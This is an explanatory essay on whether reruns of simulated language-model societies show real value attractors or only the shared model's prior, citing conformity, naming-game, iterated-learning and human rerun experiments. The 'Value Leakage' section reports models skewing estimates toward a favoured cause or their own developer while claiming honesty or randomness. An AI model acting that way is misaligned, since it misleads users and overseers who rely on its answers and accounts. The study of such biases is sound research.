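De Marzo and colleagues also ran whole groups, 25 times from each of seven starting splits. With Gemma 3 27B choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly divided always settled on self-identification. When 20% to 30% of agents initially supported self-identification, some groups settled on it and others on biological sex. When only 10% did, almost all groups settled on biological sex. But with "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model settled on renewable energy from every starting split. Groups of Llama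 3.1 8B all settled on the same option even on the gender question.

The fitted curves gave two stable states for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with GPT-5 mini. To check the calculation, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model leaned against. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs where that opinion survived from those where it collapsed.

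Another of their experiments bears on whether an early AI system could permanently change a society's values. They added agents that always supported one opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 such agents were enough to bring a group of 50 over to their opinion, and the group kept it after they were removed. On the energy question, even 225 had no lasting effect. The ordinary agents remembered nothing, so only one another's current opinions kept the change in place. An auditor who questioned the members one at a time, without showing them the others' opinions, would have found no sign of the earlier pressure.

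These groups are a long way from a society with values. The prompt contained nothing relevant to the choice except a list of what others thought, so an agent looking for a reason to choose one side would find only the majority. β might well be lower if agents had a persona, a memory or an argument to consider. De Marzo and colleagues also apply "misalignment", the word in their title, to any group that settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, even if the choice is about pizza.

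Their agents are also identical, unlike the members of a real population. Suppose β is still 1.5, but half the agents have a bias of +1 and half have a bias of −1. The biases cancel out across the group, so the equation for identical agents would predict that it ends at 93% for one side or the other. If we instead average the responses of the two kinds of agent, the only stable state is an even split, in which 95% of each half supports its own side. So to use the method on a population with personas, a researcher has to measure a separate curve for each kind of persona and then combine the curves.

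The result on starting points may also depend on how agents communicate. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had agents exchange written messages over several rounds and scored the sentiment of each message. They compared the results with the standard model, in which each agent moves to a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions, so the final opinion is a weighted average of the initial ones. The agents typically reached agreement, and disagreement shrank about as fast as expected from the network's structure. But their final opinions depended mainly on the topic and the model's own leanings, and hardly on their initial opinions.

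Yazici and colleagues' agents behaved as though the bias in the equation were too large for a second stable state. Perhaps a model can express its own leaning more when it writes a message than when it picks one of two labels. A researcher who used only written discussion might conclude that history makes little difference, even if using only lists of opinions might have led them to conclude that it often decides the outcome.

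### Group size and the limits of the calculation

The equation describes an infinitely large group, in which chance averages out. In the example with h = 0.05, B wins only if support for A falls below 42%. If 50 agents start evenly divided, chance typically moves support for A by about 7 percentage points, so it may well fall below 42%. With 5,000 agents, chance moves it by only about 0.7 points, and A will win almost every time.

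Flint and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the naming game, where the state of an agent is its memory. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The first term counts the agents that lose memory k, and the sums count those that acquire it. The group is in equilibrium when the two balance for every k. Flint and colleagues then worked out whether small departures from each equilibrium would grow or shrink. Physicists call this a mean-field calculation because each agent responds to the average state of the group.

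The simulated groups settled where the calculation predicted once they were large enough for the outcome to be certain. The size needed ranged from two agents to about 10,000. In smaller groups, the calculation still shows the stable states, but which one the group reaches can depend on chance.

According to the calculation, a group of GPT-4o agents that had already agreed on "White" would stay there, even though large groups always chose "African" in the simulations. The simulations could not show this because Flint and colleagues started every run with empty memories, which made the society look as if it had only one attractor. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, both words were stable in all 11 pairs, although large groups starting from scratch always chose the same word from each pair. With Llama 3.1, by contrast, a group that had agreed on "man" would have drifted away from it, whereas "woman" was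 stable.

These results also explain how larger groups can be both more predictable and more dependent on their history. When De Marzo and colleagues increased the group size from 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed about the same or rose, and the bias tended to weaken. If anything, these changes make a second stable state more likely. But chance matters less in a larger group, so researchers who add agents should also add starting points. Otherwise, the growing agreement between runs will be misleading.

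The method soon becomes impractical as the agents' situation gets more complex. Flint and colleagues could measure the response to all 1,365 memories possible with two words, but with ten words there are about ten billion. When agents converse freely, their possible memories can't be usefully listed, so the researcher has to go back to rerunning the society or describe its state much more crudely.

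Measuring only a few memories can be worse than measuring none. Downes and colleagues tested seven memories before they ran their groups, including the pair of histories that should show which letter has the advantage. In the version that addresses the model as the player, the responses to that pair favoured Q, but all 20 runs ended with M. A response to one history affects the outcome only in proportion to how often agents have that history, which depends on everything else they do.

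### More than two options

When there are several options, how stable each one is depends on which other option challenges it. Ashery and colleagues had found that switching from one convention to another can be easier than switching back. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the critical mass, which is the share of committed agents needed to replace one convention with another, for every pair among eight words for emotions. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair, the figures were 21% and 29%.

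So there may be no single answer to how firmly a society holds a value. With eight options there are 56 figures to measure, one for each pairing of an established option with a challenger, and they also vary between models. Flint and colleagues point out that they studied a fixed list of options with equal payoffs, in groups that each used a single model. Values seldom form a fixed list or have equal payoffs, and a real society of people and chatbots would not consist of copies of one model.

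A society can also settle into many local cultures instead of one shared state. In Robert Axelrod's 1997 model, each agent has several cultural features and is more likely to interact with neighbours who resemble it. When two neighbours interact, one copies a feature from the other. Change stops when every pair of neighbours shares either all of their features or none.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, recreated Axelrod's model with 100 language-model agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent had five features, such as musical taste and political orientation, with five possible values for each. After 100 rounds, the average similarity between agents had risen only from about 0.20, the level expected by chance, to 0.24. Half of all neighbouring pairs matched on at least three features, up from 12%, but about 65 distinct cultures remained. Wang and colleagues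 conclude that the agents reproduced Axelrod's finding that neighbours can become more alike while the society stays diverse.

That conclusion may be premature. With five features and five values per feature on a grid of this size, Axelrod's simulations typically ended with a single culture. Many cultures survived when he allowed more values per feature. He also ran his simulations until no further change was possible, while Wang and colleagues stopped after 100 rounds. Their agents may copy one another more slowly than agents following Axelrod's rule, or the run may have stopped before they finished changing. Running the simulation for longer, and running Axelrod's rule on the same grid, would help to decide between these explanations.

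Wang and colleagues ran the experiment three times, which is enough to show that diversity can last for 100 rounds but gives little evidence about which cultures survive. There are 3,125 possible combinations of features and vastly more ways to arrange them on the grid, so no two runs are likely to end in exactly the same state. For a society like this, a researcher can map only broader properties, such as the number of cultures or the most common political orientation.

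Researchers then need to test whether such a feature recurs more often than it would by chance. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes repeated runs of a 50-agent social world from identical starting conditions. Some pairs of agents formed ties in several runs. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs, so if each run produced 50 ties at random, two runs would have about two ties in common by luck. Sociable agents would raise that number because they form many ties in every run. The study found more repeated pairs than either luck or sociability could explain. A researcher who finds that two reruns both ended with, say, religious farmers and secular teachers needs to make the same comparison before treating the match as a result.

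### What the maps leave out

Most of these maps place a whole society on a line between two opinions, but people hold many values and trade them off against one another. Someone may support both free speech and protection from hate speech, and change their mind about which should give way when a new case comes up. Even ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 combinations of answers. A society could look settled on each question separately while the links between the answers were still changing, and those links might determine how it responds to the next question.

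The researcher also has to list the options in advance. In a debate between "marriage for opposite-sex couples only" and "marriage for all couples", civil partnerships are a third option that somebody had to invent. Once it exists, people who had firmly rejected one side may move, and the old basins no longer describe the society. Agents in free conversation can propose new options, but then the researcher can't calculate the equilibria from a table of responses and may not know which proposals to count as the same. Rerunning the society also can't produce an idea that the model would never generate.

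Finally, the maps hold institutions fixed, but a society changes its institutions to fit its values. In the earlier example with β = 1.5 and h = 0.10, suppose 88% of people support B, the view they lean slightly against. If a new law or school curriculum raises h to 0.15, that stable state disappears, and the society moves until about 96% support A. In a real society, the 88% who support B might block the change or pass a law that makes A harder to express. The basins then depend partly on who is in power, and they may shift before the society settles in one.

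## Find out whether the endpoint comes from the model

Even if the society settles on nearly the same values in every rerun, whatever its starting point, the language model may be the reason. In most simulated societies, every agent is the same model with a different persona. All the agents in all the reruns therefore share one model prior, the preferences and expectations that the model acquired in training. If each agent drifts slightly towards the model's default answers, the society drifts there too, and the result looks like an attractor in the society's values.

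### How a slight leaning imitates an attractor

An invented calculation, which doesn't come from any study, shows how little drift is enough. Let v be a society's average support for some moral rule, from 0 to 1. Each round, people move part of the way towards the position a that an AI adviser recommends, and developers then retrain the adviser so that a equals the new v. The simulated people also close a share λ of the gap between v and the model's prior, p. If k is the strength of the adviser's pull, then

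new v = v + k(a − v) + λ(p − v)

The adviser starts every round in full agreement with the society, so the middle term is zero. If λ is also zero, v never changes. Any level of support is then an equilibrium, and the adviser fits the society's values perfectly at every level.

Now let λ be 0.05 and p be 0.6. The gap between v and 0.6 shrinks by 5% a round, so after 50 rounds 7.7% of it is left (0.95⁵⁰). A society that starts at 0.2 ends near 0.57, and one that starts at 0.8 ends near 0.62. A researcher would probably report a single value attractor at about 0.6, though nothing in the society itself pulls v toward that value. In the first round the two societies move by only 0.02 and 0.01, and a researcher checking single agents could easily miss shifts that small.

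More seeds, more starting points and longer runs would only make the finding look firmer. Repeating the experiment with a different model could show that the endpoint depends on the model. If the new model's prior were 0.3, the same two societies would end near 0.29 and 0.34.

### Chains of learners

The theory behind this effect predates today's language models. It comes from research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the behaviour of the previous one. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains of learners who share a prior and update it by Bayes' rule. If each learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability given the evidence, the chance that a late learner holds a hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner saw.

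For example, suppose the learners are fishermen who either share the catch or keep it, and their prior gives sharing a probability of 60%. Each learner watches one act by his predecessor, who follows his own rule 95% of the time. A learner who sees sharing adopts the sharing rule 97% of the time, and one who sees keeping adopts it 7% of the time. A sharer is therefore followed by a keeper 7.9% of the time, and a keeper by a sharer 11.8% of the time. At these rates, the proportion of chains with a sharer settles at 60%, the same as the prior. Even if every chain starts with a keeper, 53% have a sharer after ten generations.

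So a shared prior doesn't always produce a single endpoint. A hundred reruns of this chain might end with about 60 at sharing and 40 at keeping, which a researcher could mistake for two basins of different sizes. Continuing the runs would reveal the mistake, because the chains would keep switching between the two rules.

If learners always pick the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much evidence passes between generations. But the general tendency doesn't require perfect Bayesian reasoning, and imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction seems to be enough. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work that found similar dynamics in learners trained by gradient-based optimization, the method used to train neural networks.

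This happens with people too. In an experiment by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), participants were arranged in chains, and each learned the relation between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, the chains converged on positive linear relations within one to four generations, whatever the first participants had seen. A real society might therefore settle on some values because human minds find them easy to learn. A simulation could reproduce this correctly if the model's prior matched people's, so a shared prior is not a flaw in itself.

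A member of a society usually learns from several people, not just one, and this changes the result. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) modelled an infinitely large population in which each learner saw three utterances, each from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. With the same 60% prior and 5% error rate as in the fishing example, the language favoured by the prior took over if at least 44.65% of the population spoke it at the start. Otherwise, the other language took over. When both languages started with equal shares, the favoured one reached 98%, even when the prior favoured it by only 51% to 49%.

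Smith's learners had to choose one language even when their evidence was mixed, so they tended to choose the one they heard most. The prior moved the boundary between the basins, much as the bias h does in the conformity experiments by De Marzo and colleagues. So finding two basins doesn't rule out the model's influence either. Smith notes that learners who realize their teachers may speak different languages might behave differently.

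All these chains also leave out evidence from the world. If the fishermen could see that villages sharing the catch survive bad winters, the endpoint would depend on that evidence as well as the prior. Simulated agents who only talk to one another have no such evidence, so their endpoint depends mostly on their prior.

### Using the drift to measure the model

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) produced this drift deliberately. For one question, they told GPT-4 a man's age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each question and treated the final answers as GPT-4's prior. Depending on the question, the chains took between one and eleven steps to settle.

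In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads, and its estimate set the odds for the next ten flips. Chains of these estimates started from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, but most ended near 0% or 100%. If these had been opinions in a simulated society, a researcher might have reported polarization.

Zhu and Griffiths start a model from many starting points, feed its answers back to it and see where it ends up. Someone rerunning a society of identical agents does much the same, but attributes the endpoint to the society. Zhu and Griffiths' results also offer some hope for simulation, since GPT-4's priors looked similar to people's on causes, coin flips and everyday quantities. But the comparison was mostly by eye, and a model could match people's expectations about how long cakes take to bake without matching their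 moral leanings.

### Retold texts and free conversations

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for attractors in written text. They gave a model a text by a human author and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers tested six models on 20 texts.

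One of the texts was an angry message to someone who had sneered at the writer's combat experience in Vietnam. Repeated instructions to continue the text led GPT-3.5 to turn it into a tribute to a dead friend, and repeated instructions to take inspiration from it led to an appeal for empathy and authentic relationships. When GPT-3.5 was told only to rephrase it, the final version still ended the friendship, but more politely. Looser instructions generally produced stronger attraction. Perez and colleagues point out that simulated societies often give agents a lot of freedom, so they may be especially prone to this attraction.

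They estimated each attractor by fitting a line to the first and last values of a property such as toxicity:

last value = I + s × first value

The attractor's position is I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. In the invented society above, s is 0.077, so the attractor is at 0.6 and has a strength of 0.92. The method recovers the model's prior exactly, but a society that was itself drawn to 0.6 would give the same numbers. A strength near 1 shows only that the starting value no longer predicts the final one. The final values could still be scattered, or form two clusters, as the positivity scores did with both Llama 3 models.

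The attractors differed between models. For example, texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. A single answer also poorly predicted where a chain would end up. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine.

Conversations can drift in the same way. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that when two copies of the model talked without an assigned topic, they usually turned to consciousness and then to gratitude and spiritual unity. Two copies of a model have the same leanings, so neither is likely to pull the conversation back.

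In an early study of simulated debates, Chuang and colleagues (2023) found that agents drifted towards the scientific consensus. Perez and colleagues cite this as evidence that agents, unlike people, are strongly biased towards factual information. But the agents' opinions fragmented when Chuang's team prompted them to show confirmation bias, so whether they agreed depended on the prompt.

Later tests on opinions have given mixed results. In the written discussions run by Yazici and colleagues, the model's leanings and the topic largely determined the outcome, but the groups De Marzo and colleagues studied could often settle on either side.

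### Values that a model doesn't disclose

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) give reasons not to rely on agents' own explanations of why they changed their minds, although asking for them would be the easiest way to look for a leaning. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet under which the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version reversed the rule. The bet has no bearing on the number of spots, so a systematic difference between the two sets of estimates reveals a bias.

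Most models showed some bias towards the good cause. In one example, a donation would go to the good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, its estimate fell from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that the answer was honest. Qwen models more often stated openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

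The biases also varied by developer. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI, while GPT models showed no bias on this question. When asked to choose at random between two leisure activities, several models tended to choose the one they had said they preferred, and mostly presented the choice as random.

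Betley and colleagues did not test simulated societies, and they call many of the biases small. But the invented society needed a pull of only 5% a round, and agents might apply a small bias hundreds of times. The same problem affects models used as judges. In one experiment, coding agents gave higher scores to answers labelled as the work of more capable models, even though the same model had written all of them. A judge that rates agents' values should therefore not see which model or experimental condition the agents came from.

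### Was the simulated adviser independent of the citizens?

The simulation by Qiu and colleagues is the closest thing so far to a test of the loop between AI and society. In it, 100 citizens converged near one end of the scale while consulting an authority that summarized their own views. The citizens' starting opinions came from a Reddit forum.

According to the main text, the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the citizens and the authority, so they were not independent. The feedback loop could explain the convergence, but so could a leaning that the citizens and authority had in common. (An appendix table lists a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the authority. If that is correct, the two were at least separate models, though still not necessarily independent.)

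The prompts may also have contributed. They told citizens that the authority had expertise, and instructed them to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to reply that the issue was complex. Such instructions make both conversion and extreme views more likely. In one published exchange, a citizen with only "slightly elevated trust" in the authority believed that the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had damaged her legacy by not retiring earlier. The authority replied that her decision showed resilience and dedication, and the citizen immediately concluded that her resilience justified staying.

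Qiu and colleagues report that the groups converged on extremes in eight runs, across different topics and starting distributions. Knowing whether runs on the same topic reach the same extreme from opposite starting majorities would help separate the effects of the loop from those of a shared leaning. A loop that only amplifies the initial majority should lead to opposite extremes, while a strong enough leaning in the model should lead to the same one.

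A version in the appendix comes closer to separating the citizens' influence from the authority's. Only the authority was a language model, and the citizens followed a fixed mathematical rule. The group's average belief in the statement "Barack Obama is a good president" started at 50% and ended at 89%. The rule gave the citizens no view of Obama, so the rise must have come from the authority or from chance. The researchers could rerun the experiment with "Barack Obama is a bad president". If the authority favours Obama, belief should fall, but if it tends to endorse whatever statement it receives, belief should rise again. If chance decided the direction, the direction should vary between random seeds.

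They also describe a design they abandoned. Simulated users consulted a tutor and updated a shared list of facts and moral statements, and the software dropped the lowest-ranked items whenever the list grew past 100. In two of three runs, a single topic eventually took over the whole list (research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other). The takeover disappeared when the researchers stopped cutting the list to 100 items, so they concluded that the cutting was probably the main cause and left this version out of the main results. A model swap might not have revealed this problem, because the same limit would have applied to every model.

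Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop among real users, who don't share a model prior. In about 838,000 conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT models, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward after each of three model updates. But diversity rose over the whole period among GPT-3.5 users, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Even a clear result would show only that the updates somehow affected what people wrote, not where their values would settle.

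### Changing the model

The most direct test is to give the citizens a different model and keep everything else the same. With Gemma 3 27B, groups could settle on either side of a question about gender, but when De Marzo and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1 8B, groups could settle on only one, so the second endpoint had depended on the model.

An endpoint can also be partly due to the model. Suppose that in the invented society, consequences written into the simulation also close 5% of the gap between v and 0.3 each round. The society then settles at 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and the model's prior of 0.6. With a new model whose prior is 0.4, it settles at 0.35. The endpoint moves half as far as the prior, so half of the pull comes from the model. To calculate this for a real simulation, researchers would need to measure each model's prior separately, perhaps with chains like those of Zhu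 and Griffiths.

The adviser and the citizens need separate model swaps because only the adviser represents a language model. Real chatbots expose their users to their leanings, so the adviser's leaning is part of what the simulation should study. The simulated citizens represent people, so a leaning they all get from their model is an error unless real people share it.

For example, suppose model X has a prior of 0.6 and model Y a prior of 0.2. Each round, the citizens close 3% of the gap to their own model's prior, and the adviser moves them 2% of the way towards its model's prior. The society would settle at these values:

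| | Adviser uses X | Adviser uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens use X | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Citizens use Y | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Someone who used model X throughout would see only the 0.60 and couldn't tell the two influences apart. Testing all four combinations shows that changing the citizens' model moves the endpoint by 0.24 and changing the adviser's moves it by 0.16. The models should be similar in size, since Minegishi and colleagues found that larger models have more influence.

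Mixing models within the population is more realistic than using one model for everyone, but the results are harder to interpret. When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B in a chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models. If a mixed society agrees on a value, the agreement may just reflect a compromise between two models' priors, or the influence of the more persuasive model.

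Comparing a tuned model with its base model, the version before chatbot tuning, can help show where a leaning comes from. In the retelling chains, tuning strengthened the pull towards a low level of toxicity but barely changed that level, so the base models probably already leaned that way. For text length and difficulty, tuning changed the levels towards which the texts were pulled.

If a simulated society becomes tolerant only with the tuned model, its tolerance probably comes from the developer's training. If it also becomes tolerant with the base model, the tolerance may come from the text the model learned from. That text is a somewhat more human source than the developer's training, but people who write a lot online are not a random sample of a society. Base models are also worse at following the instructions in a simulation, so part of the difference between the two models' results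 may have nothing to do with values.

### Changing the question

Researchers can also test for a leaning without changing the model by rewording the options while keeping their meaning and consequences. For example, they can replace "inheritance tax" with "the rule about estates" and a description of how it works. If the endpoint changes, the agents were responding to the name. An unchanged endpoint doesn't rule out a leaning, because the model may still recognize the policy from its description, as it may recognize the naming game.

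Researchers can also give the same society control questions, where they already know how to interpret the result. For example, they could ask whether a village should hold its fair on the first or second Saturday in June, with no reason to prefer either date. If every run chooses the first Saturday, the model or the prompt favours it, and researchers should be suspicious when every run also agrees on a moral question. If every run reaches agreement but the date varies between runs, the agents are good at coordinating, and agreement within a run is weak evidence of the merits of what they choose.

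As a control with a known answer, the researcher could simulate an English town in 1840 and ask the townspeople what causes cholera. Many people at the time blamed bad air, and John Snow didn't publish his theory that cholera spread through water until 1849. If the townspeople agree on contaminated water within ten rounds, without new evidence, they are using knowledge from the model's training. If the simulation can't keep out modern knowledge about cholera, it probably can't be trusted to keep out modern views on punishment or the rights of women.

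This control could fail even if the moral simulation worked, because models may have firmer knowledge of medical facts than of moral views. So it makes sense to include moral controls too, such as a question on which two real societies started with similar views and later diverged. If both simulated societies end with the view that is more common in the model's training text, the simulation did not capture whatever made the real ones diverge.

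A researcher could also adapt the method that Betley and colleagues used with the giraffes. Two societies could debate the same water-sharing rule. One would be told that a charity will benefit if it adopts the rule, and the other that the charity will benefit if it rejects the rule. If the charity has no connection with the town or its water, this information shouldn't affect which rule works better. A difference between the endpoints would show that the agents responded to the charity, but people might too, so the researcher would need a human comparison to know whether the response was unrealistic.

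### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

Even if several models lead the society to the same values, those values may still come from the models. Developers train them on much of the same text and tune them for similar kinds of helpfulness and politeness, so they may have the same prior. In that case, swapping one model for another changes very little. Most of the models in the giraffe test were biased towards the good cause, so it would not be surprising if societies built on them all became generous.

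A rough calculation shows how much this overlap weakens the evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks an endpoint is equally likely to come from the society's own processes or from the model's prior. If it comes from the society, a second model should reproduce it 90% of the time. If it comes from the first model's prior, a second model with an unrelated prior might reproduce it by luck 10% of the time. Agreement would then raise the probability of the society explanation from 50% to 90%. But if similar training would make the models agree 80% of the time anyway, agreement would raise it only to 53%. Disagreement would lower it to 33%, so in this case a failed replication is more informative than a successful one.

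Adding five more models of the same kind would provide little new evidence. It would be better to use models that differ in what they learned, such as one trained only on texts written before 1800 or several trained mainly in different languages. However, such models may be less capable, so a difference between their endpoints might reflect poorer reasoning rather than different values.

Researchers can also fine-tune two copies of a model to lean in opposite directions on the value in question, much as Törnberg and colleagues trained paired copies on feedback from different political audiences. They would then run the society with each copy, using the same personas and starting distribution. If the endpoint follows the trained leaning, the model's prior strongly influences it. If both societies reach the same values, that is better evidence that the society's own processes produced them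 than agreement between two commercial models would be, provided the trained leanings last. Light fine-tuning might wear off during long conversations, and both copies would then return to their original prior.

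## Compare the simulation with human groups

Even if a simulation reaches the same endpoint with different language models, people might never reach it. Researchers therefore have to compare the simulation with human groups, preferably ones that have also been run more than once. Experimenters have rerun human groups by starting several copies of the same online group, keeping them apart and checking whether they reached the same outcome.

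### Human groups that experimenters reran

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The software randomly assigned each newcomer to one of nine separate "worlds", all of which started with zero downloads. In eight of them, people could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, they saw only the names of the songs and bands, so its download counts measured each song's appeal without social influence.

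The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The experimenters ran the study twice, and the hits were bigger and harder to predict when the website listed songs in order of popularity instead of at random.

They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Some of this difference is luck, since two groups that never influence each other will still download somewhat different songs. So they randomly split the ninth world, which had no influence, in half 1,000 times and measured the difference between the halves. The eight worlds with influence differed from each other significantly more than the halves did. A control run in which agents don't interact can provide the same baseline for a simulated society.

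*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to politics. In the simpler of its two experiments, 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar topics, such as robot lawyers. In eight of the ten worlds, participants saw which party's members had been more likely to agree so far, but not by how much.

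This information more than doubled the average gap between the parties, but the parties often switched sides from one world to another. On a statement about genetic information, Democrats were in favour and Republicans against in two worlds, and the reverse was true in two others. Across all the issues and pairs of worlds, the party more likely to agree changed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Anyone who saw only one of these worlds might have concluded that the parties disagreed deeply on the issues.

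Macy and colleagues also report that the parties switched sides on 13 of the 20 issues, but that count understates how arbitrary the outcomes were. With eight worlds, an issue can come out differently in at most 16 of the 28 pairs of worlds, so 13 such issues could explain changes in at most 37% of pairs across all 20 issues. The count presumably leaves out the weaker reversals. A reanalysis by Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), *The marginal majority effect*, found that on 19 of the 20 issues, the party inherently less likely to agree ended up more supportive in at least one world.

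Much depended on who answered first. The party gap among the first ten participants predicted the gap among everyone after them (r = 0.67). The gap in the worlds without influence was a weaker predictor (the paper gives r = 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another). An AI system that gives its opinion on a new issue before most people have one would be in a similar position to those first ten participants.

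The second experiment used the same 20 statements, but participants also had to explain their party's position and could win $100 by predicting which party would agree more. Many predicted the opposite of what earlier participants had done, which weakened the influence. The worlds without influence now predicted the outcomes better (r = 0.69) than the first ten participants did (r = 0.42). So whether an issue's history matters depends partly on the setting where people discuss it, and a simulation has to reproduce that setting as well as the people.

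Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few prior opinions, and they accept that religious and ideological commitments affect views on subjects like abortion. Their results are better evidence about how a society takes sides on a new question than about whether it could have ended up with different views on an old one.

### Conventions, tipping points and categories

Researchers also ran the naming game with people first, well before anyone tried it on language models. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015), participants earned money for choosing the same name as their partner, with no reward for agreement across the group. Groups in which any two members could be paired still came to share a name, and the pattern of connections affected whether a group reached agreement.

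In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a committed minority has to be to change a convention the group has already agreed on. They placed 194 people in ten online groups and waited until each group had agreed on a name for a pictured face. Then they introduced confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the others adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the new name took over only in the group with the extra confederate.

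Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. In their mathematical model, the critical mass depends on how many past interactions people take into account. A memory of about 12 interactions fitted their participants, and people with shorter memories would be easier to tip. The length of the experiment may matter too. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) found that in many versions of its rule-based simulation, even small minorities always won eventually if they could move around the network.

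A simulated society should therefore reproduce the sharp change from failure to success under the same conditions, not just land near 25%. The populations that Ashery and colleagues tested needed from 2% to 67%, so most of them did not even land near 25%.

Separate human groups given the same task sometimes reach similar results. *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) reports an experiment in which people sorted a continuum of unfamiliar shapes into categories. The 1,480 participants played in 80 pairs and 60 larger groups, with 15 groups each of 6, 8, 24 and 50 people. Small groups arrived at very different categories from one another, while large groups arrived at similar ones.

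Flint and colleagues found something similar with language-model agents, whose outcomes became more predictable in larger groups. People also share preferences that a large group can amplify, so a researcher can't dismiss an endpoint as artificial merely because large simulated societies always reach it. The researcher would need to check whether simulated groups converge on the same things as people, and at about the same group size.

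### Using the spread as a target

These experiments provide targets for how much outcomes should differ between reruns, which averages can't. Suppose Democrats are the more supportive party on ten of the 20 statements in every world, both in the party experiment and in a simulation of it. The averages would match even if the ten statements were the same in every simulated world. But then the party more likely to agree with a given statement would never change between simulated worlds, whereas among people it changed 49% of the time.

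Researchers can make the comparison more demanding by including questions on which human groups don't lock in on the less appealing answer. Gelastopoulos and colleagues compared the party experiment with two others. One asked mostly about matters of taste, such as which of two artworks people preferred. The experimenters gave the less appealing option a false lead of about 110 votes to 10, but it still lost on all seven questions. The other experiment used trivia questions, and groups locked in on the less appealing answer for some but not others.

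Their explanation rests on two quantities. Let d be the difference in how often people choose the two options when both are equally popular. If 55% choose B and 45% choose A, d is 0.10. Let M be the jump in the probability of choosing A when A goes from just behind to just ahead. If that probability jumps from 35% to 55%, M is 0.20. Once A is ahead, most newcomers choose it, so it can stay ahead although people inherently prefer B. In general, a group can lock in on the less appealing option whenever M > d, and the probability that it does is at least

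2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M]

In the example, this gives about 13%, so ten runs could easily miss it.

Across the three experiments, groups locked in on the less appealing option in at least one run for 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, but for only 5 of the 26 where it was not. Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated M and d from the same experiments they were explaining, so the match is better evidence of a good fit than of predictive power. A separate analysis with held-out data gave broadly similar results.

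Researchers can measure both quantities fairly easily in agents by showing them slightly different majorities around 50% and recording what they choose. With a sudden jump at 50% and little further influence, A could settle at 55% support. The agents that De Marzo and colleagues tested instead followed a smooth S-shaped curve. On such a curve, a less appealing option can last only if conformity is strong, and it then attracts nearly everyone. If people settle at 55% and agents at 93%, the simulation has the wrong mechanism even if the same option wins.

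The human targets also have weaknesses. Eight worlds are very few for any single question. If Democrats support a statement in six of eight worlds, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 35% to 97%, so researchers need to pool many statements. Some human groups may have stopped before they settled. Macy and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the music experiment in which the worlds were slowly converging towards the world without influence. They found no such convergence in their own data, but couldn't rule it out over a longer period.

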